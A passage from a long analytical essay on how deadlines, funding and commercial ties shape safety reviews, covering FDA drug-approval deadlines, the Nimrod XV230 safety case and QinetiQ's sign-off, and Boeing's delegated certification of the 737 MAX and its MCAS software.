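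The deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 3.3 times the odds of a discontinued dosage form. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs leave the market. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA objected at once. Its staff could not reproduce the numbers, and the agency sent the journal a detailed letter. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Yet Carpenter's team placed only about 28% of drugs in that group. The two sides may have been counting from different dates. Carpenter's team measured time from a drug's first submission,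 whereas the FDA sets a new target date when a company resubmits an application after a refusal. If so, many drugs in the comparison group had also met a deadline, but after a second round of review, and that extra round could account for part of the difference in safety.

Carpenter published a correction within months. He admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too, KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the first version, 14% of drugs approved soon before their deadlines later had a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

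Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The correction reduced the odds ratio from about 5.3 to about 3.4, and a gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. But the result depends on so few drugs that if three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the remaining gap could plausibly be due to chance. The dispute over how to classify a few drugs therefore put the whole result in question.

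The 2012 study used 337 drugs from the years after the Act and allowed for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, though this estimate was still imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1.5 to 32. The odds of a boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and safety alerts were also more frequent. Discontinued dosage forms had been clearly more common in 2008, but the odds were now only 1.54 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with otherwise similar ones and found the link with safety problems in many, but not all, of these checks.

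In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also rejected this version. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had written one of the letters in 2008. He and his co-authors say that the 2012 study omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

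Both sides have a stake, since Carpenter was defending his work and Nardinelli his agency. The most likely source of bias in the comparison is the difficulty of the application. Reviewers can finish an easy file early, but a drug with a worrying side effect takes them until the deadline, and that side effect may later lead to a warning. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more safety problems even if the deadline did not cause them. Difficulty cannot fully explain the result if the hardest files run past the deadline, because those drugs were in the comparison group and should have raised its rate of problems. But the available controls, such as novelty and priority status, measure difficulty only roughly. There is strong evidence that deadlines affect when drugs are approved, but at most suggestive evidence that they make approvals less safe.

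A safety withdrawal comes close to the definition of a false acceptance, whereas a new boxed warning often means that the drug was worth approving but its label omitted a danger. This difference matters because the mechanism that Carpenter and colleagues propose mostly concerns labels. FDA staff write the label and consult outside advisory committees at the end of a review. Drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before a committee than earlier drugs. Those approved just before the deadline seemed less likely still, although the difference was clear in only one of two statistical models. Committees discussed the label at every one of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, and only two of those discussions were brief. A reviewer who skips the committee to save time may therefore lose advice on warnings even when the approval is correct.

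None of these studies can detect cases where reviewers under time pressure wrongly reject a drug. Carpenter and colleagues left out unapproved drugs, partly because the FDA did not consistently release data on them. They note that a refusal just before the deadline sends the work back to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation. If hurried reviewers sometimes refuse good drugs for this reason, the figures above do not include the resulting harm.

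### What faster review is worth

Even on Carpenter's corrected numbers, the excess of problems among deadline drugs is about nine drugs in 13 years. That has to be weighed against the benefit to patients who received all the other drugs sooner. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the Act with largely eliminating the "drug lag", the delay between new medicines reaching patients elsewhere and reaching Americans.

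Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawal times to try to compare the Act's benefits with its costs. They estimated that companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion from selling drugs earlier, and that consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much of a new drug's value its maker could capture while the patent lasted. They estimated the total gain to be equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

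To estimate the worst-case losses, Philipson and colleagues blamed the Act for every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted in its first ten years, and assumed that nobody had benefited from those drugs. That gave at most about 56,000 lost life-years. Subtracting this from the lowest estimate of the gain still leaves a net gain of 84,000 life-years.

The comparison favours speed by a wide margin, but it is less conservative than it looks. The life-years gained were converted from money, based on what people paid for the drugs, rather than counted from patients who lived longer. The losses cover only drugs that left the market, so the 56,000 excludes any injuries from drugs that stayed on sale but carried a warning too late.

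The answer also depends heavily on estimates of risk. If each of the 27,000 or more deaths attributed to Vioxx shortened a life by little more than two years, the years lost to that drug alone would exceed the supposed upper limit for all withdrawn drugs together. But it would probably be unfair to blame the Act for those deaths. The trial that ended Vioxx's sale found a doubled risk of heart attack and stroke in patients who had taken it for more than 18 months. A few more months spent reviewing the original application would not have revealed a danger that appeared only in longer trials, though they might have led the FDA to demand such trials sooner.

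Most of the benefit of faster review may also have come from the extra funding. The Act introduced new staff and deadlines together, and the number of people in the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. With more reviewers, the agency can work faster without being less careful. Philipson and colleagues estimate the value of the Act as a whole, while Carpenter's studies concern the last weeks before a deadline. Both could be right, since the Act could have saved many lives even if slightly more flexible deadlines would have saved more.

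Around the time of the 2008 study, the FDA relaxed its insistence on meeting the targets, and officials stressed to reporters that managers could miss them.

### Visible and invisible victims

The main theoretical argument for deadlines is that reviewers would otherwise be too slow. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on the website FDAReview.org, argues that the FDA's mistakes are easier to see when it approves a bad drug than when it delays a good one. A bad drug injures identifiable people, who complain, sue and prompt an investigation, so the medical system tends to correct the mistake. When the FDA delays a good drug, no particular patient can show that it would have saved them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, also attributes the FDA's caution to fear of blame for the products it approves.

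Deaths from delayed drug approval are hard to trace, but the victims are not necessarily invisible. People with a fatal disease know they have it and often know that a company is testing a treatment, so they can organise and make themselves heard at the FDA before they die.

AIDS patients pressed for faster drug review in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to benefit drug companies and people with diseases, especially those who were politically organised. Congress took up their cause and tied part of the FDA's funding to review deadlines.

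The argument from invisible victims describes the FDA of 1980 better than the FDA of today, because the Act reversed the asymmetry for one kind of error, the missed deadline. A missed deadline is certain to appear in the agency's yearly statistics, and the threat to its funding follows quickly. The damage from a hurried approval is uncertain and may take years to emerge, and no one may ever trace it to the review. Carpenter and colleagues use this contrast to explain why an agency might protect its record for promptness at the expense of its reputation for accuracy.

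Campaigners can also win faster approvals than they later want. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS advocate who later said of the faster approvals, "We have arrived in hell". He regretted that activists and regulators had together put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked, and that early approval had taken away the trials that would have shown which drugs patients should take. He did not mention deadlines specifically. Many AIDS patients owed their lives to early access.

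In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for early Alzheimer's disease, another condition with well-organised patients. Ramachandran, a physician who testified at a congressional hearing on renewing the user fees, objected that the agency had relied on an unvalidated substitute for clinical benefit and had approved the drug despite its advisory committee's safety concerns. An agency that feared only visible harm would have had good reason to follow its advisers and refuse approval.

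Patients without an organisation still get almost no attention, and neither do those who would have benefited from drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive. Blame for delay is therefore real but uneven, and it depends on how well patients can campaign as well as on how many are dying. A shorter deadline for every drug does little to correct this.

### What reviewers report

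Reviewers' own accounts can also reveal pressure. In late 2002 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, surveyed FDA scientists about drug review. According to PEER, an association for public employees who raise concerns, the Office polled 846 scientists and 47% replied.

The best-known result comes from the Office's question about whether scientists had ever felt pressure to approve a drug, or to recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. According to Fox News' *Survey*, 63 of the 360 who answered (18%) said yes. They were about 7% of everyone the Office polled. The true share could be near 7% if the scientists with a grievance were the ones who replied, or well above 18% if many of them were afraid to reply. The answers also don't establish where the pressure came from, and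 a supervisor's honest disagreement may feel like pressure to a scientist. The question did not cover pressure to refuse approval.

Complaints about time were more common and more specific. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter drug review, cites the finding that 58% considered six months too short for a priority application, while 25% considered 10 months too short for a standard one. The difference suggests that staff objected mainly to the shorter deadline rather than to deadlines in general. The shorter deadline applies to the drugs with the most to offer patients and often the least precedent. However, Carpenter's 2012 study did not find a stronger link with safety problems for priority drugs.

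In the same survey, half of the scientists thought the FDA allowed scientific disagreement to some extent, and fewer than a third thought it allowed wide leeway, according to MDedge, a medical news service. The agency's procedures for resolving disagreements are the main protection from pressure for a reviewer in the minority, but only 17% of the scientists considered them adequate.

These figures reached the public in two stages. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003) summarised part of the survey. It praised the agency's expert reviewers and its cooperation with companies, according to The Hospitalist, but warned that "workload pressures increasingly challenge the effectiveness of the review process". California Healthline's *Some FDA Scientists Felt Pressured To Approve Prescription Drugs, Survey Finds* reports that government officials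 emphasised the finding that FDA scientists and drug companies had confidence in the agency's decisions. The full results came out almost two years later, after PEER and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Those results give the officials some support. Most scientists reported no pressure to approve, and three-quarters of those who judged the standard deadline did not call it inadequate. They were more worried about what happened after approval, since two-thirds lacked high confidence that the FDA adequately monitored drugs already on sale. If that worry was justified, the deadline studies will undercount the agency's mistakes, because an agency that monitors poorly will issue too few warnings and withdrawals.

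The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed nearly 6,000 FDA scientists in 2006, and about 1,000 (17%) replied. Of those, 18% said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to exclude or alter information or conclusions in a scientific document. The Inspector General's survey also produced a figure of 18%, but the match is a coincidence because the two surveys asked different questions. The lower response rate and the sponsor's known position make the 2006 survey weaker evidence of how common such requests were. Both surveys are still evidence that some scientists experienced them.

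After an earlier inquiry among the FDA's medical officers, the doctors who review drug applications, Public Citizen had already asked for better measures to protect them from pressure by industry, Congress and the agency's own senior staff. Including senior staff is important because reviewers seldom hear directly from a company's lobbyists or a hostile senator, but they do hear from a division director who has a target to meet.

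### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the agency's newest scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a decision within one to two months of a company's final application instead of the usual 10 to 12. The company must send its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days ahead. A team of specialists studies the material in advance and then discusses it in a single-day meeting, much as hospital doctors meet to decide on a cancer patient's treatment. The FDA can take longer if the data are incomplete or the main trial is ambiguous.

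Some of the time could be saved without cutting any analysis, because in an ordinary review the file waits its turn in several offices, and a team that handles it all at once can remove that waiting. The early submission also gives reviewers more time than the advertised one to two months. But the deadline studies cover targets of six months or more, so they offer little guidance on how much checking reviewers still do in such a short review. The 58% of scientists who found six months too short for a priority drug would presumably doubt that it gives them enough time.

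The choice of drugs creates a separate pressure. Makary's criteria included unmet medical needs, innovative cures, and whether a product would bring drug manufacturing back to the United States as a matter of national security. A factory's location has no bearing on whether its drug is safe, though it may be a good reason to review the drug sooner, as long as the standard of proof stays the same. But by the time reviewers open the file, the head of their agency has publicly named the product a national priority. Refusing it would disappoint the company and also embarrass him, a risk that the 1992 Act did not create.

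Political appointees and senior officials do not always push towards approval. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, who had just become head of the FDA's vaccine centre, overruled staff reviewers who had supported wider use of Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna. He limited both vaccines to older people and those at higher risk, arguing that the benefit to others no longer clearly outweighed rare harms. Who was right depends on evidence that he and the reviewers interpreted differently. The agency later released memos recording the disagreement, so outsiders could compare the two arguments.

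The ordinary deadlines are also due for renegotiation. The current version of the Act expires on 30 September 2027, and BIO points out that the FDA would then lose its authority to collect the fees. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that Congress has renewed the drug fees together with those for generic drugs, medical devices and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), so a failed bill could interrupt all four at once. Companies would suffer too, because their applications would wait while the FDA lost staff. But they could survive a slower year more easily than the FDA could replace three-quarters of its drug-review budget, which weakens the FDA's position if it wants to ask for more time.

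## The Nimrod safety case: an independent adviser that did not object

Unlike the FDA, which can refuse a drug, a consultant can only advise the client who pays it. Britain's Ministry of Defence used the technology company QinetiQ as a consultant when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. QinetiQ signed off the manufacturer's work without reading the manufacturer's reports. On 2 September 2006, the year after the ministry completed the safety case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

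In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed the ministry, QinetiQ and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and criticised ten people by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that he had no statutory powers, worked in ministry offices and borrowed some ministry staff. But he risked less by offending the ministry than its regular advisers did, since his career lay elsewhere and his report would go before Parliament.

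### A hot pipe where fuel could collect

The fire began in a compartment beside one of XV230's fuel tanks, where a duct carried hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes such pipes as reaching 400 degrees, so any fuel that touched an exposed part of the duct could ignite. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in another speech that the crew could not have put the fire out, because they could not reach that part of the lower fuselage and it had no automatic extinguishers. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the first warnings came eleven minutes after the aircraft had taken on fuel from a tanker in flight. The fire breached the pressurised hull within about a minute of smoke entering the cabin.

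Engineers had created this hazard in stages over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 to feed an extra air-conditioning unit, and permanently installed in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, though it could have leaked from a pipe coupling.

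### How the ministry came to accept the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, which Pennington quotes. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the Review's executive summary, BAE wrote the first two phases. The customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, was the ministry office that looked after the fleet, and it wrote the third phase itself. QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

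Two of these three parties were judging their own work. BAE had absorbed both companies that introduced the design flaws. The project team decided whether to accept BAE's part of the safety case, but when it took over the remaining hazards it also became an applicant, deciding whether its own claims were good enough. Only QinetiQ had no part in either the design or the safety case.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had not yet shown that the open hazards were under control, and the unclassified ones had no risk rating. Many hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. Some were both open and unclassified, including the danger of fire from the hot-air duct (hazard H73).

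BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was properly completed and ready to sign off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. Both accepted this and, in Haddon-Cave's words, fell into "a false sense of security". Neither read BAE's reports carefully, though doing so could have protected them.

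The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong. The team also had a recent warning, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004.

George Baber, who had led the project team, later told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Hindsight explains why the danger looked greater after 14 deaths, but not why the team approved the case with so much of the analysis missing, since BAE's list already had a numbered but unfinished entry for H73.

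### What QinetiQ did and did not do

According to the executive summary, QinetiQ never clarified its role. The project team was also at fault because it had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ did not check whether BAE had rated the risks appropriately or included evidence that it had reduced them. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. It then signed off BAE's work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

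Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Being lax means not doing the work, which is different from being compliant, or going along with what others want. The evidence that QinetiQ was lax is very strong, because its staff had not read the reports. It is harder to know whether they would have objected if they had read them.

Laxity and compliance can also cause each other. An adviser who wants to object has to read the documents, find a fault and defend the point in front of engineers who know the aircraft better. An adviser who agrees has to do none of this, just as the pollution auditors in Gujarat could file a passing report without taking samples. A QinetiQ employee who had not read the reports had no grounds to object when everyone else at the Nimrod meetings seemed satisfied.

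QinetiQ could not ground the aircraft, but the project team wanted its signature. QinetiQ could probably have forced a second look at the open hazards by refusing to sign until BAE resolved them. Its weak legal position is therefore a poor explanation for its failure to object.

### Who paid the adviser

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who were hired by the polluting plants, QinetiQ worked for the customer rather than for the company that had written the reports. That should have helped, because a customer who will fly the aircraft has good reason to want the truth about it. But the customer's project team also had reasons to want the safety case finished. To object, QinetiQ would have had to tell its own client that the safety case could not be finished yet.

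QinetiQ had close commercial ties to the ministry, which it had been part of until the government turned it into a company and sold most of it. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the ministry still provided about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition, and kept a 19% stake, according to The Register (2007). ITPro's *Qinetiq deal cost taxpayers £100 million* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later criticised both the sale and QinetiQ's position afterwards as a trusted adviser to the ministry.

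These figures make a loss of future income (*F* in the threshold rule) a plausible reason for QinetiQ to avoid upsetting the ministry, but they don't establish that it was the reason. The Register notes that much of QinetiQ's work was running test sites and firing ranges that the ministry had to use, so one awkward report about the Nimrod would hardly have endangered most of that revenue. The staff on the Nimrod contract may have cared more about their own relationship with the project team, which company accounts do not measure. Haddon-Cave's recommendation to correct flaws in the relationships among the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ makes sense even if nobody at QinetiQ calculated what an objection would cost.

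### Cuts, haste and a long service record

The project team was managing the safety case while its superiors demanded savings. The government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998 led to years of cuts and reorganisation in the armed forces. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Nimrod Review's chapter on this period, describes a 3% budget cut over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which included the project team, had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. The chapter lists 20 reorganisations and savings programmes. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget to get ahead.

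Rejecting the safety case would have meant paying for more analysis, and perhaps paying for modifications or restricting flights. Commanders needed the aircraft in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the Nimrod's replacement was late. The project team was therefore under pressure to avoid public expense and disruption to operations, as well as to meet its own savings target.

The reorganisation also removed people who might have challenged the team. The RAF lost its post of Chief Engineer and its full airworthiness audits, and the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". The Inspectorate of Flight Safety disappeared too. In 1998 its review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its usual activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

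Time pressure is easiest to see in BAE's part of the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned the first two phases badly, rushed them and cut corners. But the whole project took almost four years, so the haste was probably due more to poor management than to an impossible timetable.

He gave special weight to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced writing the safety case to filling in forms. In the threshold rule, this belief lowers *p*, perhaps so far that further checking no longer seems worth the delay. People can hold such a belief sincerely, without money or career pressure having created it, though both make it more comfortable to hold.

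The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By 2004 the aircraft had flown with all three design changes for only about 15 years, and even a long record leaves room for rare accidents. If a certain kind of fire happened on average once in 3,300 flights, a fleet would still have about a 5% chance of making 10,000 flights without one. Using the record as a reason not to look for faults also defeats the purpose of a safety case, which is to find the faults that experience has not yet revealed.

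### How much of the Review's account is inference

The unresolved hazards, the unread reports, the signature and the savings targets are documented, but Haddon-Cave's account of motives and causes required more judgement. He had to infer what BAE's managers intended in order to conclude that the company deliberately withheld information. He also concluded that the loss was avoidable, which assumes that a better safety case would have led the ministry to correct the fault in time. That is likely for a fire hazard this severe, but it cannot be tested.

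He also called the organisational pressures a significant causal factor in the loss, but said only that they went "some way to explaining (whilst not excusing)" the personal failures of Baber and one of his colleagues. Presumably, many offices with the same savings goal did not approve an unfinished safety case. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, objects that the failures began before 1998, that earlier audits and reports had recorded them, and that Baber should have inherited a safety case already in progress. If so, the 1998 Strategic Defence Review may have worsened existing neglect.

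BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The exact source of the fuel is uncertain because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. But the British and American military and civil experts who examined the evidence supported the official finding, and every fuel source that Haddon-Cave considered viable led to the same hot duct. Uncertainty about the fuel source also does not change the state of BAE's hazard list.

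In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, a company that appears from the statement's dates to be BAE later accepted "full responsibility" for failures to follow internal procedures between 2001 and 2004 and apologised unreservedly. QinetiQ appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to oversee its own investigation and assess how it organised its advisory work. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the ministry's mistakes in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

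### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave called the ministry's system of safety cases "ineffective and wasteful" and wanted shorter "Risk Cases" that concentrated on the serious dangers. He also wanted the ministry to write them itself, so that the people responsible for an aircraft would have to understand its hazards instead of paying a contractor to understand them.

Haddon-Cave also did not favour grounding aircraft whenever there was doubt. The coroner had recommended that the Nimrod fleet stop flying until the RAF completed certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected this as a misunderstanding of the legal standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable rather than zero. He followed the fleet's condition throughout his inquiry and never found cause for an urgent interim report. Grounding the Nimrods would have deprived troops in Afghanistan of surveillance, which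 a reviewer worried only about another fire could easily overlook.

He proposed an independent airworthiness authority to oversee the new arrangements. Ainsworth told the House of Commons in December 2009 that the ministry would create such an authority and change its relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010. It regulates military flying but does not run the fleets or manage their budgets, so its staff do not have to find a 20% saving from the aircraft whose safety they oversee.

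The Authority is independent of the people it regulates but not of the ministry. In 2015 the ministry made it part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which also includes the military's accident investigators. If an accident exposed a mistake by the regulator, those investigators would have to criticise their own colleagues.

The Authority's decisions to restrict aircraft that commanders wanted to fly, and how ministers responded, would be better evidence of its independence than its accident record, because disasters on the scale of XV230 are rare. The loss of XV230 killed more British service personnel than any other single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

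## The Boeing 737 MAX: reviewers employed by the applicant

QinetiQ was at least a separate company from the one whose engineers' work it signed off. When an American manufacturer designs an airliner, many of the people who check the design for the government are the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing employees checked most of the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board and bringing the total to 346 deaths.

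Both crashes began with a bad reading from a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that pushes the nose down when the angle seems too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it switched on again after the pilots had countered it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times, and few pilots knew it existed.

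The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection is more reason to doubt the report's judgements of blame than the Boeing emails and presentations it cites, which it does little to undermine. A Senate Commerce Committee report of late 2020, written under a Republican chairman and based on the accounts of 57 whistleblowers, also found that FAA managers favoured the companies they oversaw.

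### How delegation works

Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA lets a company set up an internal unit to act on the agency's behalf. Its members decide whether a part or design meets FAA regulations, and they inspect what the factory has built. The FAA keeps the final decision on the design as a whole. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members in 2021. Boeing pays them, its managers influence their appointment and appraisals, and many also have an ordinary engineering job at the company.

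The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, but it used to supervise them differently. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the FAA appointed engineers individually, usually for a year at a time. Each had an FAA adviser with similar expertise, and the FAA could let an appointment lapse if the adviser was dissatisfied. The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005, and Boeing joined it in 2009. From then on, Boeing chose the members of its ODA unit, and the FAA checked Boeing's procedures rather than each person's work.

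The change reversed the incentives. Previously, an engineer who approved a bad design risked losing the appointment, but now the company chose the reviewers and would suffer from any delay they caused. The FAA expected the unit to be independent of the rest of the company and therefore free from pressure. The union representing FAA engineers objected at the time that less specific oversight would eventually make flying less safe.

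The FAA delegates mainly because it cannot employ enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60 unit members. Fifteen of the 24 managers and staff the Inspector General interviewed there were worried about staffing. The office had no dedicated specialist in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, when it reviewed the MAX.

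The FAA intended to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016 and all of them by February 2017, including the plans that covered MCAS. Handing over more tasks as a project advances is sensible if the design has settled, but Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, during the handover, and the FAA did not fully understand the redesigned system.

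The FAA also faces little legal risk from a mistaken approval. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that victims of a fire on a Boeing 707 could not sue the agency for certifying a design that broke FAA rules, because the agency has discretion over how closely to check. The FAA has since cited that discretion as a basis for deciding how much to delegate. The Senate Commerce Committee objects that the ruling concerned only liability and did not reduce the agency's duty to find that a design complies.

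### The race with Airbus

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing kept the old airframe and fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so it added MCAS to compensate. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money.

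Pilot training mattered at least as much as the schedule. Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

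Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who resigned in 2015 over the design, told the Senate Commerce Committee that his manager had argued against changes he proposed by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The quotation is Ewbank's recollection, but the reasons for refusing synthetic airspeed also appear in Boeing's emails.

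The crashes and the grounding eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion. With that sum and the Southwest discount, the threshold rule gives a rough estimate that avoiding simulator training made financial sense only while the chance of a disaster was below about 1% to 2%, assuming the training would have prevented it. The estimate leaves out other airlines and puts no value on the lives lost. Even so, people who sincerely thought the chance was one in a million would not have seen the decision as a gamble. What Boeing's staff believed about MCAS and told the FAA therefore matters as much as the pressure they were under.

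### How Boeing presented MCAS

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to the FAA. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the tail automatically. A unit member agreed, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA the reason for the decision.

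Boeing already had a reason to treat MCAS as dangerous. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it should not have, and he found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four unit members knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents.

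In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a stronger version of MCAS that could move the tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of MCAS failures for the stronger version.

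Some unit members did notice the danger. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, another raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Neither employee's concerns led to an adequate change, and the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. These reviewers had found the faults that later brought down both aircraft, but they took their objections to the applicant rather than the regulator.

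They may have stayed silent outside the company because they were under pressure, because they respected the test pilots' opinion, or because no rule required disclosure. Michael Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that Boeing required unit members to get permission before contacting the agency. Such a rule makes objecting risky even for someone who has never been threatened, because asking for permission reveals the objection to the boss.

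Pressure on FAA staff explains less of the MCAS decision, because a reviewer who doesn't know about a fault cannot resist pressure to accept it. In the threshold rule, pressure changes *D* and *H*, the losses from the two errors, while concealment lowers *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the danger. FAA engineers who thought MCAS was a small change to a familiar system could have approved it without fearing for their careers. Joe Jacobsen, a retired FAA engineer, estimates that six to eight of his experienced colleagues would have spotted the flaw if someone had briefed them. He said so after the crashes, when the flaw was obvious, but his claim is plausible because relying on one sensor is a basic weakness.

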